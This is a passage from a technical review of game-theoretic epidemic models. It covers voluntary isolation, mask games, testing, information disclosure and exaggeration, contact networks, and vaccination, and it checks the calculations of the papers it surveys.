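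If everyone knew their own status, all infected people would isolate, healthy people could live normally, and the infection would stop spreading. When people can't tell, they act on their belief A. Let v be the rate at which a fully active healthy person becomes infected, and σ the rate at which an infected person develops symptoms. While a player feels well, her belief changes at the rate

dA/dt = (1 − A)(vu − σA).

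A person's belief that she is infected rises with activity and falls with time spent without symptoms. For example, if v is 0.5% and σ is 20% per day, the belief of a fully active person who starts out healthy rises towards v/σ, or 2.5%, and never exceeds it. If someone isolates with a belief of 22% and remains well, her belief falls to 9% after five days and below 4% after ten.

Olmez and colleagues prove that a player's best policy can be to stay fully active while A is below a threshold and isolate while it is above. In effect, she quarantines after a risky contact until enough days have passed without symptoms. The proof requires that the rest of the population's behaviour stays constant, the risk of infection is low enough and symptoms appear quickly enough. If infected people's activity exceeds a critical level, a player isolates whatever she believes about her own infection status.

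The assumed costs determine the direction of the policy. Below the critical level, a person certain she is healthy goes out because she gains more from activity than she risks. A person certain she is infected isolates because the cost of endangering others exceeds the reward. Without that cost, suspecting she was infected would give her no reason to stay at home. The paper derives the equations for an equilibrium, in which individual policies and the course of the epidemic are consistent with each other, but does not solve them.

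In a follow-up, *How does a Rational Agent Act in an Epidemic?*, Olmez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) add people who recover without ever having symptoms. A player who feels well must now assign probabilities to being susceptible, infected and recovered. The authors prove that if she starts out healthy and stays active, her belief that she is infected still cannot exceed v/σ, apart from a small allowance for infections that occur even in isolation. Their evidence for the threshold policy is numerical. In their solutions, v/σ lies below the threshold when few infected people are active, so she does best to stay active.

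The infection can still spread. Suppose infected people develop symptoms at a rate of 20% per day and recover without symptoms at a rate of 13.3%, so 40% never develop any. If an active infected person infects others at a rate of 0.5 per day, she infects 1.5 people on average before she recovers or notices symptoms and isolates. When active infected people make up 1% of the population, each person who feels well puts her own chance of being infected below 2.5% and goes out. In a large city, thousands of the people who go out are infected, and the outbreak grows. Eksin and colleagues found that empathy could stop an outbreak, but the sick players in their model knew they were sick.

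This argument explains how an outbreak can start among people who would isolate if they knew their status. It doesn't predict how large the outbreak becomes, because Olmez and colleagues hold the activity of infected people fixed. As infections rise, v also rises and people increasingly suspect that they are infected, so they eventually start to isolate.

### Identical people who behave differently

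Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos (2021), in *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, study players who never learn their own infection status, even from symptoms. Each player knows only her probabilities of being susceptible or infected, the population's average level of contact, and the density of infected people in public places. Every week she chooses how much contact to have, between a minimum for essential needs and a maximum set by the government, and infecting others does not lower her payoff.

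When people bear no cost for infecting others, a person who thinks she may already have had the disease is less careful. Kordonis and colleagues prove that if two players differ only in their initial chance of being susceptible, the one with the higher chance never has more contact than the other in any week. Suspicion of infection leads to more contact in this model and to isolation in Olmez and colleagues' model. Which prediction is right depends on whether people bear this cost.

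Players with identical preferences and initial beliefs can behave differently in equilibrium. Suppose people choose one activity level u for a whole season, and a person with level u escapes infection with probability e^(−u). A cautious person with u = 0.4 has a 33% risk of infection, and a sociable person with u = 0.75 has a 53% risk. If infection lowers a person's payoff by 100 and the additional contact raises it by 19.8, both choices are equally good. A level halfway between them is worse than either, as in the game of Lagos and colleagues, so the population splits into cautious and sociable people. The split can sustain itself because if more people became sociable, infection would rise and caution would become the better choice.

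If everyone started the season susceptible, the cautious person now assigns a 67% probability to still being susceptible, and the sociable person 47%. Caution is therefore worth 30% less to the sociable person than to the cautious one, which gives her a reason to remain sociable.

Kordonis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that players with the same preferences can be ranked by caution, meaning that of any two, one has at least as much contact as the other in every week. This ranking makes the equilibrium much easier to compute. A player who chooses between minimum and maximum contact each week for a year has about 4.5 quadrillion possible plans, but players use at most 53 of them in any equilibrium.

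In a simulated 13-week wave, identical players followed different plans. Towards the end, those who had been less careful could be less likely to be infectious, because more of them had already recovered. In another simulation, where players differed in vulnerability, they fared best on average when the government capped contact at 60% of normal. The least vulnerable players always preferred a looser cap, while highly vulnerable players preferred a stricter one.

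### Two people and a mask

A game with only two players shows how easily a reasonable response to a belief can be mistaken for an equilibrium. In the mask game of Pejó and Biczok (2020), in *Corona Games*, two people meet without knowing whether either is infected. Each is infected with probability ρ. A mask costs M, and infection costs L. If neither wears a mask, an infected person always infects a healthy one, but one mask on either of them prevents this. If the other person wears a mask with probability q, buying one is worthwhile when

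M < ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − q)L.

The factor ρ(1 − ρ) is the probability that the buyer is healthy and the other person infected.

In the paper's example, Alice knows nothing about Bob, so she sets both ρ and q at 50%. Infection would cost her $1,000 in lost wages, so her best response to this guess is to pay up to $125 for a mask. If Bob reasons the same way, he will certainly wear a mask at any price below $125, and Alice doesn't need one. In the equilibrium where both randomise in the same way, each wears a mask with probability 1 − M/250, where M is the mask's price in dollars. Alice's guess of 50% is therefore correct only if a mask costs $125.

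The paper concludes that wearing no mask is the equilibrium for a wide range of parameters. The later version, *Games in the Time of COVID-19* (Pejó and Biczók, 2021), repeats this conclusion in its introduction but also contains a theorem that exactly one player wears a mask. The proof treats a mask as worth buying if the other person has none, because the risk, ρ(1 − ρ), is never above 1/4 and infection costs far more than four masks. But an upper limit on the risk cannot show that the risk is high enough. At the paper's estimate of ρ, 0.25%, a mask is worth buying only if infection costs more than about 401 masks, so nobody wears one if infection costs 300.

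The equilibria depend on the price of a mask, M. If M is below ρ(1 − ρ)L, there are two equilibria in which exactly one person wears a mask and a third in which both randomise. If M is above that threshold, neither person wears one. A planner would still want one mask at any price up to 2ρ(1 − ρ)L, because it protects both people. With ρ = 5%, L = 100 and M = 6, neither person buys a mask and their expected losses total 9.5, compared with a total cost of 6 if one of them did. The price of anarchy, the ratio of these two totals, is about 1.6.

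Another theorem in the 2021 paper gives the right conditions for imperfect masks. Let e be the fraction by which a mask reduces the wearer's risk, and f the fraction by which it reduces the other person's. Then

- both wear masks if M/L is below e(1 − f)ρ(1 − ρ),
- one does if M/L lies between that value and eρ(1 − ρ),
- neither does if M/L is above eρ(1 − ρ).

Setting e and f to 1 gives the perfect mask and restores the case that the earlier theorem leaves out. The paper's numerical example contains a different mistake. It sets e to 1/3 and f to 2/3, and reports that both people wear masks if infection costs more than 1,800 times as much as a mask and that neither does if it costs less than 600 times as much. Those thresholds are for e = 2/3. With e = 1/3, they are about 3,600 and 1,200.

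With the correct conditions, the solutions are Bayesian Nash equilibria, but only in a trivial sense, because neither player has any private information.

Symptoms would give them private information. Suppose again that ρ is 5%, 40% of infections are symptomless, and L is 100. A person with symptoms knows that she is infected and has no selfish reason to wear a mask. A person without symptoms has a 97.9% chance of being healthy and a 3% chance of meeting someone with symptoms, who will not be wearing a mask. Even if everyone else who feels well wears a mask, her own is worth 0.979 × 0.03 × 100, or 2.9. At a price of 2, people wear masks exactly when they feel well in the only equilibrium. Two people who feel well therefore both wear masks when they meet, whereas one mask would have been enough without information about symptoms.

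### From a well-mixed population to a network

Both models by Olmez and colleagues, and the one by Kordonis and colleagues, assume a well-mixed population. Bremaud and colleagues distinguish between age groups and between settings such as schools and workplaces, but people mix at random within them. The mask game has two players, and its extension to larger groups draws each player's contacts at random. None of these papers proves that its results hold on a contact network.

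Olmez and colleagues conclude that people who feel well stay active. This conclusion would be the most likely to change on a contact network, because it depends on everyone facing the same rate of infection, which keeps each person's estimated chance of being infected low. If people hear about their contacts' symptoms, someone whose friend falls ill could raise her estimate from 2% to 22% overnight and cross the threshold at which she isolates. Isolation would then begin around known cases, where it prevents the most infections. Extending the result to a network would require proving that these estimates stay low even among people close to a case.

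A threshold policy is also harder to define on a network. In the 2021 model, a single number describes a player's belief, so beliefs can always be ranked by how strongly she suspects infection. Olmez and colleagues point out that this ranking is lost once people can recover without symptoms. On a network, a player might also need a probability for every combination of her contacts' states, a problem Lagos and colleagues avoided by using population shares.

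People would also learn from other people's choices. A friend who cancels dinner may suspect that he is infected, and his other friends may be at risk. In a mean-field game, one person's cancellation gives no information about the population, but in an equilibrium on a network, people's beliefs would have to account correctly for why each contact stays at home.

The ranking of players by caution relies on everyone facing the same epidemic at the same time. If an outbreak reaches one neighbourhood in the second week and another in the sixth, their residents may be careful in different weeks, so neither group is more cautious throughout. A proof for networks could start with players in equivalent positions, such as those on a ring where everyone has two neighbours, and show that they still split into cautious and sociable groups.

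Another approach would be to prove that the mean-field results become accurate as people have more contacts and their infections become nearly independent. Such a proof might justify using the results for a large network with random links, but not for households, where a few people repeatedly expose one another.

### Farms that learn from experience

*A Few Bad Apples* (Enright and Kao, 2015) simulates 1,024 farms on a contact network, either a square grid where neighbours share fences or a complete network. Farmers can see which neighbouring farms are infected but don't know how well different precautions pay. Each turn, a farmer chooses between a safe action, such as buying certified disease-free animals, and a cheaper, riskier one. This choice affects the risk of bringing in infection from outside but not the risk from infected neighbours. Farms can be infected repeatedly, as in an SIS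 model.

In the standard setting, a healthy farm receives an average payoff of 0.8 if it took the safe action and 0.9 if it took the risky one. Infection lowers either payoff by 0.45. The safe action therefore makes up for the 0.1 difference in a given turn if it lowers the chance of infection by more than 22 percentage points.

Farmers rate the two actions from experience, with separate ratings for each combination of their own farm's status and their neighbours'. After each turn, a farmer halves the old rating of the action he took and adds the difference between the payoff he received and the best payoff he had expected from either action. The next time he is in the same situation, he chooses the action with the higher rating. "Idealists" keep their original expectations, while "realists" replace the expected payoff of the action they took with the average of the old expectation and the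 latest payoff.

This difference can trap a realist in risky behaviour. Suppose a farmer expects 0.75 from the safe action and 0.70 from the risky one, and both ratings start at zero. He takes the safe action, but his farm becomes infected and he receives 0.35, so the safe action's rating falls to −0.40. He then switches to the risky action. If his farm is infected every time, an idealist's rating of the risky action falls to −0.30 and then to −0.45, and he returns to the safe one. A realist learns to expect less, so the same losses disappoint him less. His rating of the risky action never falls below −0.25, so he never tries the safe action again.

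The simulations show the same pattern on a larger scale. Realists took more risks than idealists, and more of their farms were infected. Enright and Kao conclude that farmers need information about the average benefits of precautions, because a few unlucky experiences can mislead them.

A small number of farmers who always take the risky action can also do a lot of harm. When that action had a 30% chance of bringing in infection, prevalence among idealists was about 15 percentage points higher with 1% of such farmers than with none, and 23 points higher with 5%. When the chance was lower, these farmers mattered less because most others were already taking the risky action. They also did less harm when their farms were clustered, because they had fewer cautious neighbours to infect.

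The effect of differences between farmers depended on the network. Enright and Kao compared a uniform industry, where infection harms all farms about equally, with a divided one, where it harms half of them severely and the other half not at all. On the complete network, the divided industry always had higher prevalence. On the grid, the division made prevalence less extreme. Among idealists, the uniform industry had less infection than the divided one when neighbours rarely infected one another, and more when they often did.

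These figures are averages over 500 runs, and Enright and Kao do not prove that the farmers' choices reach an equilibrium. Learning would be even harder if neighbours' infections were hidden. A farmer whose animals fell ill after he took the safe action would not know whether the precaution had failed or a neighbour had infected them. To learn correctly, he would have to update his beliefs about both possibilities at once.

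## How testing and public information change behaviour

In the games described so far, players judge their risk from symptoms, case counts and news about their contacts. A health authority can test people and isolate those who are infected, or it can tell people more about the danger they face. Either step changes how risky a meeting is or seems to be, and therefore how many meetings people have.

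### Why more testing can lead to more infection

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2020), in *Testing, Voluntary Social Distancing and the Spread of an Infection*, study a game in which people's choices create the contact network. Each person chooses a level of social activity x between 0 and 1. People i and j become contacts with probability ηxᵢxⱼ, where η is the chance that two fully active people meet. An infection starts with a random person and spreads along each of an infected person's links with probability β. An authority tests each infected person with some probability and isolates those it tests. Isolation lowers β but may not bring it to zero, because some contacts happen before the result arrives.

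A person's payoff is the value of her social activity minus her probability of infection, minus a small amount if she is tested. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that more testing would lower everybody's risk if activity levels were fixed, but people choose their activity after learning how much testing there will be. Each additional unit of activity adds less to a person's risk than the last, so she does best by either being fully active or staying at home, as in Lagos and colleagues' game with hidden infection.

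The model becomes simple if isolation is immediate and the population is so large that active people have very many contacts. An outbreak then reaches every active person unless it starts with someone at home or the authority isolates the first case. If the authority tests infected people with probability t,

risk of an active person = active share of the population × (1 − t).

Suppose infection causes a loss of 1, half the population values full activity at 0.4, and the other half values it at 0.2. The equilibrium changes with t as follows.

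| Probability of testing, t | Who is active | Risk of an active person | Average share of the population infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% of the high-value group | 40% | 16% |
| 20% | the whole high-value group | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | the whole high-value group | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | everyone | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | everyone | 10% | 10% |

With no testing, people in the high-value group are indifferent between going out and staying at home, because activity is worth 0.4 to them and carries a 40% risk of infection. If testing lowers that risk, more of them go out until the risk returns to 40%, so each active person is as likely to become infected as before. The same happens in the low-value group when t rises from 60% to 80%.

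More testing therefore raises infection whenever some members of a group go out while others who value activity equally stay at home. When nobody is indifferent between the two, as between 20% and 60% in the table, a little more testing lowers infection without changing anyone's behaviour. If the disease is more contagious or isolation is slower, it takes more testing before everyone is willing to be fully active.

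The additional activity makes no one better off. A low-value person who goes out when t is 80% gains 0.2 from activity and loses 0.2 from the risk, so her payoff is zero, the same as staying home. Even a small cost of testing then makes it best to leave tests unused. In the example, an authority that can tell the groups apart should test only the high-value group, using enough tests for up to 30% of the population, and leave any further tests unused unless it has enough for roughly 80%. With enough for less than 10%, it should test nobody. Acemoglu and colleagues describe everyone as inactive in this last case, but in their own equilibrium analysis some high-value people still go out.

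They also prove that an authority that can limit people's activity would always use all its tests. With tests for half the population, it could test the whole high-value group and order everyone else to stay at home. Nobody would infect anyone else, and the average payoff would be 0.2 instead of 0.1.

The rise in infection depends on many people valuing activity equally. If their values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, more testing would never raise infection in this simple version of the model. Testing half of all infected people would lower the infected share from 25% to only 22%, because people would become more active. Without that change in behaviour, the share would fall to 12.5%. The robust conclusion is that behaviour offsets some of the benefit of testing, and it outweighs the whole benefit only in special cases.

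### When tests miss people and rules are hard to enforce

Phelan and Toda (2021), in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, examine tests that miss many infections. In their model, forward-looking players face an SIR epidemic in a well-mixed population. An infected person learns her status with a fixed probability. Anyone without a diagnosis or confirmed immunity has to infer whether she is susceptible, infected or immune.

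The paper separates two externalities of going out. The static externality is the risk of infecting others today, and the dynamic externality is the effect on future prevalence. They can work in opposite directions because someone who catches the infection now and recovers can no longer pass it on later.

An authority that can enforce restrictions for only a short time cares about the static externality. Phelan and Toda prove that such an authority always wants undiagnosed people to be less active than they choose to be, but that the gap is at most a constant times the share of the population with an undiagnosed infection. If 5% of people are infected and tests find a fifth of them, that share is 4%. If tests find nine-tenths, the share falls to 0.5%, and the upper limit on the gap is one-eighth as large. Better testing reduces the need for a lockdown because fewer of the people a lockdown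 would keep at home are infected.

An authority that can enforce its rules indefinitely may want more activity than people choose. If a vaccine is decades away, the best policy in the simulations encourages activity before the population reaches herd immunity and discourages it afterwards, which avoids unnecessary deaths.

In a model with parameters chosen to fit COVID-19, the best lockdown reduced the welfare loss from the epidemic by less than 10% compared with voluntary distancing. Quarantining diagnosed people was effective even when tests missed many infections. People who know they are infected have no selfish reason to stay at home in this model, so quarantine changes their behaviour far more than a lockdown changes that of people who are already cautious.

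### Getting the right people to ask for a test

When tests are scarce, an authority would like to give them to the people most likely to be infected, but only individuals know about their own recent contacts and mild symptoms. Charging for tests would sort people partly by wealth. Tröger (2024), in *Optimal testing and social distancing of individuals with private health signals*, instead uses required social distancing to get people to reveal what they know.

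Suppose a test is worth 50A − 5 to someone who believes her probability of infection is A. The test is worth nothing at 10%, and people who believe their probability is lower would rather avoid it. Quarantine lowers everyone's payoff by 10.

If tests are plentiful, the authority may want to test everyone whose chance of being infected is above 4%. A person at 4% would accept a loss of 3 to avoid the test, so the authority imposes restrictions that cause a loss of 3 to anyone who does not ask for one. An example is requiring a negative test to enter a restaurant.

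If tests are scarce, the health authority may want to test only people whose chance of being infected is above 30%, although a test is worth having for anyone above 10%. Tröger's solution is a lottery in which the authority tests a random half of those who ask and quarantines the rest. A person at 30% values the test at 10 and quarantine at −10, so she is indifferent between asking and not asking. Someone at 20% values the test at only 5 and does not ask, while someone at 40% values it at 15 and does. The threat of quarantine deters low-risk people from asking, and the people who end up in quarantine are those most likely to be infected.

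Tröger finds that the best scheme gives everyone who asks the same chance of a test, however high their risk. If the public costs and benefits are small, the authority should test everyone who asks and impose no restrictions on untested people. In extreme circumstances, it should quarantine everybody and test nobody.

The scheme assumes that quarantine is equally unpleasant for everyone. Someone who suspects she is infected has less to fear from going out but may worry more about infecting others, and Tröger assumes that these effects cancel out. In the earlier example of deciding whether to go out, this requires the disutility of endangering others to be exactly 9.6. The studies of HIV testing that Tröger cites found effects in both directions. He expects the scheme to remain close to optimal if the two effects differ only moderately.

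### Alerts that are sometimes false

An authority can also influence players through information alone. It can announce a disclosure rule, which specifies what message it will send them given what it knows about infection. Economists call choosing this rule Bayesian persuasion, because the players know the rule and use Bayes' rule to interpret each message. An authority that always said the opposite of the truth would reveal everything it knew, since players would reverse each message.

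Hota, Satapathi and Maitra (2023), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics with Asymptomatic Infection*, apply this to a phone app that tells people whether they are infected. Nobody has symptoms, the population is well mixed and players are myopic. Everyone knows the prevalence, y. The app sends an alert to every infected person, but it also sends one to some healthy people. If a healthy person gets the all-clear with probability μ, then

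probability of infection after an alert = y / [y + (1 − y)(1 − μ)].

Suppose 10% of people are infected, and alerts go to all of them and to a fifth of the healthy. Then 10% of the population get a true alert and 18% get a false one, so someone with an alert has a 36% chance of being infected. Anyone who gets the all-clear is certainly healthy.

People then decide whether to use a protective measure, such as a mask, that makes them less likely to catch or spread the infection. The penalty for going without it while infected is greater than the burden of using it, so people who know they are infected use it. In equilibrium, each person makes the best choice for themselves given the message they received, and these choices together keep prevalence constant.

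In the paper's numerical example, protection cuts a healthy person's risk by 55%, infection costs 80, and the penalty is 22. If all infected people protect themselves, protection is worth 22y to a healthy person. The equations give these infection levels:

| Cost of protection | Infected share, full disclosure | Infected share, false alerts for a fifth of the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
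| 5 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 15 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| 21 | 60.0% | 58.9% |
| 21.85 | 60.0% | 69.2% |

When the cost of protection is low, at least some people who get the all-clear still protect themselves. At a cost of 5, false alerts lead some healthy people to protect themselves, but just enough others stop doing so that prevalence does not change.

At a cost of 15, healthy people who know their status go without protection, which would be worth only 13.2 to them. False alerts help here because a healthy person with an alert thinks that she has an 86% chance of being infected and protects herself to avoid the penalty. Partial disclosure gives less infection than full disclosure when protection is too expensive for people with the all-clear but everyone with an alert still buys it. The second condition is

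y × (penalty − cost) ≥ (1 − y)(1 − μ) × (cost − 22y).

The left-hand side is infected people's gain from heeding the alert, and the right-hand side is healthy people's loss from heeding it. At a cost of 21.85, an infected person gains only 0.15, so a small chance that the alert is false makes people ignore it. Infected people then go unprotected too, and infection rises above its level under full disclosure.

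The rate of false alerts that minimises infection falls as protection costs more, from about 65% of healthy people when the cost is 15 to about 15% when it is 21. Maitra, Hota and Paré (2024), in *Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics*, derive the best fixed rule for sending alerts when protection costs more than 19.8. They prove that once people have begun to ignore alerts, making the alerts more accurate lowers infection. In their simulations, a rule that changed during the epidemic did better than the best fixed rule, although the difference shrank with time.

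### Messages about the whole outbreak

Governments more often tell everyone the same thing about how serious an outbreak is. *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks* (Pathak and Kulkarni, 2022) examines whether the best rule for such messages depends on the contact network. In the model, the infection level is either high or low, and people choose how much effort to put into precautions. A person's probability of staying safe depends on the infection level and on the combined effort she and her contacts make, so contacts' efforts are strategic substitutes.

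Let e be the effort that a person without contacts would choose after hearing the message. Pathak and Kulkarni prove that, in the equilibrium with the most effort,

expected total effort = (size of the largest group with no links between its members) × (expected value of e).

Each member of that group makes the effort e, and everyone else free rides. In a star of 100 people the group has 99 members, and in a complete network it has one. A message that raises e from 2 to 3 raises total effort from 198 to 297 in the star, and from 2 to 3 in the complete network. Because the message affects only e and the network affects only the size of the group, the same disclosure rule is best for every network. A similar separation holds in the equilibrium with the least effort. If the government wants to maximise the average probability of staying safe, the network term either disappears or, in one limiting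 case, adds to the effect of preferences instead of multiplying it.

The best rule for disclosing the infection level depends on preferences. Suppose the probability of staying safe is 1 − 0.9e^(−x) when infection is high and 1 − 0.3e^(−x) when it is low, where x is combined effort and e is the mathematical constant. Each unit of effort reduces a person's utility by 0.1, and both levels are equally likely. A person without contacts exerts effort of 2.20 if she knows that infection is high and 1.10 if she knows that it is low, an average of 1.65. If she isn't told the level, she exerts 1.79. A government that wants as much effort as possible should therefore not disclose the level.

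But that additional effort does not make people safer on average. With full disclosure, the person stays safe with probability 90% whether infection is high or low. Without it, the probability is 85% when infection is high and 95% when it is low. She makes too little effort when infection is high, which is when effort would help most, and too much when it is low, so she makes more effort overall for the same average safety.

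Exaggeration maximises effort in another of the paper's examples, where people who know that infection is low take no precautions. In this example, the 0.3 in the formula is replaced by 0.05, and infection is high only 10% of the time. The rule that maximises average effort is to announce high infection whenever it is high and 46% of the time when it is low. Average effort is 0.39 under this rule, compared with 0.22 under full disclosure. The paper's formulas imply that the average probability of staying safe is 94.5% with full disclosure and 92.4% with exaggeration, although Pathak and Kulkarni state that all rules are equally good for safety in this example. Because people only partly believe the exaggerated warning, their probability of staying safe when infection is high falls from 90% to 58%.

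The separation result also depends on how the model represents contacts. In the model, a contact's precautions make a person safer, but an additional contact does not expose her to more infection. In an epidemic model, people with many contacts would face more risk and might respond differently to the same message.

Chang's (2023) Duke University dissertation, *Information Design in Controlling Epidemics*, includes exposure to infection in its model. More socially active people have more contacts. An authority knows whether the infection does mild or severe harm and sends people a message, and they then choose between low and high protection.

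Chang proves that full disclosure is best when the transmission rate is very low or very high. At these rates, either no message could change people's choices, or people already choose what the authority would want because one person's protection hardly affects anyone else's risk. At intermediate rates, people free ride on one another's protection, and hiding some information can move their choices closer to the best ones. Hiding some information can also help when few people are infected at the start, if the infection can spread through the whole network.

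The size of the benefit from hiding information is doubtful. In Chang's main example, hiding information raises welfare from −4.68 to −0.98, but the model's formulas do not allow welfare below about −2.1 with those parameters. When the example is recalculated, hiding information can still raise welfare, but only by about half a percent.

### The case for exaggeration

In the models of disclosure rules, people know how the sender chooses its messages. Lagos and colleagues simulate a simpler kind of influence, in which players believe whatever prevalence figure they receive. In their game with hidden infection, players receive the true figure multiplied by 2 or by 0.5.

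| Reported prevalence | Peak infection | Total infection | Minimum sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.7% | 25.6% | 23.9% |
| Doubled | 1.9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| Halved | 5.9% | 36.5% | 52.6% |

Doubling the reported figure cut total infection by more than half and lowered minimum sociability by only 4 percentage points. Vulnerable players gained a lot from exaggeration and lost from understatement, while the others gained slightly from either. Average payoffs were lowest when the figures were close to accurate. Lagos and colleagues suggest that a planner could use biased figures to achieve distancing without imposing it by law.

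Exaggeration might help because selfish players ignore the infections they pass on, and so take too few precautions even with accurate figures. Overstating the danger partly makes up for this. Hota and colleagues also find less infection when people overestimate prevalence by a quarter, and more when they underestimate it by a quarter. The size of the effect is less certain, because the earlier simulation of the same setting with accurate figures gave a total infection of 33.5%, only 3 percentage points below the result for halved figures.

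A more basic objection is that the players have no memory, so they can never learn that the figures are wrong. If people knew that the authority doubled its figures, they would halve them and behave as they would with accurate ones. Worse, they might keep halving the figures after the authority returned to accurate reporting. Suppose exaggeration works in one epidemic and people distrust accurate figures in the next. By the simulation's numbers, total infection would average 23.8% over the two, slightly below the 25.6% with accurate figures throughout. If the distrust lasted for two epidemics, the average over all three would be 28%, which is worse than with accurate figures throughout.

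Disclosure rules avoid outright deception, but they work only if people trust the authority to follow the rule it announced. An authority that wants as much protection as possible would be tempted to issue a warning every time, and people who expected this would ignore its warnings. Chang notes that Ely extends Bayesian persuasion to repeated messages, where persuading people now can make it harder to persuade them later. Hota and colleagues leave players and senders who look ahead as an open problem.

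Exaggeration also leads some people to protect themselves when they would not if they knew the truth. In the app example with a protection cost of 15, about 9% of the population are healthy people with a false alert, and protection is worth only about 12 to each of them. Others benefit from the lower prevalence, but the people misled into protecting themselves have no say. A government may also care more about health, or more about the economy, than its citizens do. Chang describes an earlier model by de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang in which full transparency is best when the government weighs health and economic costs as people do, and hiding information becomes useful to it when it gives much more weight to one of them.

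Finally, frightening everyone equally does not direct protection to the people whose position in the network makes it most useful. In the inoculation game on a star of 100 people, the worst equilibrium cost 1,000 and the best outcome 109. If everyone believed the danger was twice as great, the worst equilibrium would still cost 976, with 96 leaves protected and the centre unprotected. In the equilibrium that cost 991, the centre goes unprotected because its expected loss is 9 and protection costs 10. An authority that knew the network could get the centre to protect itself by overstating the danger to the centre alone by just over 11%. The leaves could then drop their protection, after which the centre would want to stay protected even if it learned the truth.

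## Simulations of different network shapes, and models that average over them

The star of 100 people is easy to analyse because everyone except the person at the centre is in the same position. Real contact networks are larger and less regular, and researchers study games on them in two ways. Some simulate players on a computer-generated network and keep every link. Others treat everyone with the same number of contacts as interchangeable, which makes the equations manageable but discards most of the detail about who is connected to whom.

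### Four networks with ten contacts per person

Lagos and colleagues ran their game of daily meetings on four networks, each with an average of about ten contacts per person:

- In the random network, any two people are equally likely to be linked.
- The block-structured network consists of well-connected groups with few links between them.
- In the scale-free network, most people have few contacts and a few people, called hubs, have very many.
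- The small-world network starts as a lattice, in which people link to those nearest to them, and adds some links between distant people.

The table gives peak infection followed by total infection.

| Network | No distancing | Neighbours' status known | Only population shares known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.2%, 82.8% | 10.2%, 42.2% | 3.5%, 31.2% |
| Block-structured | 22.1%, 74.1% | 6.1%, 38.8% | 4.0%, 18.3% |
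| Scale-free | 41.3%, 72.3% | 21.7%, 49.8% | 4.6%, 19.9% |
| Small-world | 17.9%, 80.9% | 4.1%, 18.9% | 2.9%, 7.1% |

Without distancing, the shape of the network mainly affected the speed of the epidemic. In the scale-free network, infection soon reached the hubs, which passed it to many others at once. In the small-world network, it moved from one neighbourhood to the next. The peak was less than half as high as in the scale-free network, but more people eventually caught the infection.

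The network's shape affected total infection much more when players knew only the population shares. The small-world network went from the second-highest total to the lowest, and its players also cut contact the least. At the worst point, 52.3% of possible meetings still took place there, compared with 36.1% in the random network, 23.4% in the block-structured one and 17.2% in the scale-free one. Lagos and colleagues suggest that infection lasted longest in the random network because thorough mixing sustained it even after players cut many of their contacts.

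A lattice shows why mixing has this effect. Suppose people stand in a ring and each is linked to the five nearest people on either side. On average, a contact of the first person infected has only three contacts who aren't also contacts of that person. In a random network, nearly all of a contact's other contacts would be new. Infection on the ring has fewer new people to reach at each step, so a smaller cut in meetings can stop it.

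The proposed mechanism is less convincing for visible infection. Lagos and colleagues attribute the second waves in the small-world and block-structured networks to low first peaks, which they say made players less concerned. But players with local information don't know how high the peak was. They respond to infected neighbours, however rare infection is elsewhere. A second wave could instead begin when infection reaches a group that the first wave missed, which fits the paper's observation that the random network has no remote groups and had no second wave. The figures for visible infection are also doubtful because, as noted earlier, they don't follow from the published payoffs.

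The paper reports no repeated runs for the four network shapes. It gives averages of 30 runs only where it varies the share of vulnerable players. With hidden infection, the random network's total varied by 8 percentage points between parts of the paper, so the gap of 1.6 percentage points between the block-structured and scale-free networks could easily be chance. The gap of 24 points between the random and small-world networks is three times as large as that variation, so it is more likely to be real. But each simulation started with only about ten infected people, and their positions could matter a lot in a network with separate groups.

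### When uneven degrees raise vaccination

The price of vaccination doesn't depend on how many contacts a person has, so it appeals to hubs more than staying at home does. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) compares vaccination coverage on real networks with coverage in populations where everyone has the average number of contacts. It uses records of face-to-face contact in a Malawian village, a primary school and a conference, along with three online networks. Infection can't travel along a link between two Facebook pages, so the online networks serve only as examples of networks where the number of links per node varies widely.

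In this model, births keep adding susceptible people to an SIR epidemic, and the vaccine gives complete protection. People know the average risk of infection in the whole network but not their own, so everyone vaccinates with the same probability. Let r be the cost of vaccination divided by the cost of infection. In equilibrium, the average unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection equals r. If everyone has the same number of contacts,

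coverage = 1 − 1/[R₀(1 − r)].

Uneven degrees raised vaccination coverage when the cost of vaccination, r, was low and lowered it when r was high. The effect reversed at r of about 0.39 in the village, 0.48 at the conference, 0.5 in the school and 0.3 in the online networks. The school, whose degrees varied least, behaved almost like a population with equal degrees.

Hubs affect vaccination in two opposing ways. They keep an infection going, so more people must vaccinate before it becomes rare. But when infection is common, hubs would probably catch it anyway, while many people with few contacts avoid it. The average risk is then lower than in a population where everyone has a similar number of contacts, so fewer people vaccinate.

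Both effects appear in the population where half the people have 2 contacts and half have 18, if people link without regard to degree. Here, as in the paper's examples, the transmission rate per contact is a third of the rate at which infections end. The last column shows what would happen if people knew their own risk and chose accordingly.

| | Everyone has 10 contacts | 2 or 18 contacts, average risk known | 2 or 18 contacts, own risk known |
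|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at r = 0.1 | 67% | 78% | 40% |
| Ever infected at r = 0.1 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Coverage at r = 0.5 | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| Ever infected at r = 0.5 | 30% | 36% | 14% |

Uneven degrees raise coverage at the low cost only if people act on the average risk. If people know their own risk, only those with 18 contacts vaccinate, and they protect everyone else so well that coverage falls to 40%. Infection falls too, because no doses go to people who hardly need them. Tjikundi and Broom acknowledge that well-connected people might choose differently, but leave that case for later work. The example suggests that including it could reverse one of their main findings.

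The assumption also affects what hubs do as vaccination becomes more expensive. If everyone acts on the average risk, all vaccination in this example stops when r reaches 0.58. If people know their own risk, those with 18 contacts don't stop completely until r reaches 0.82.

### Copying a neighbour

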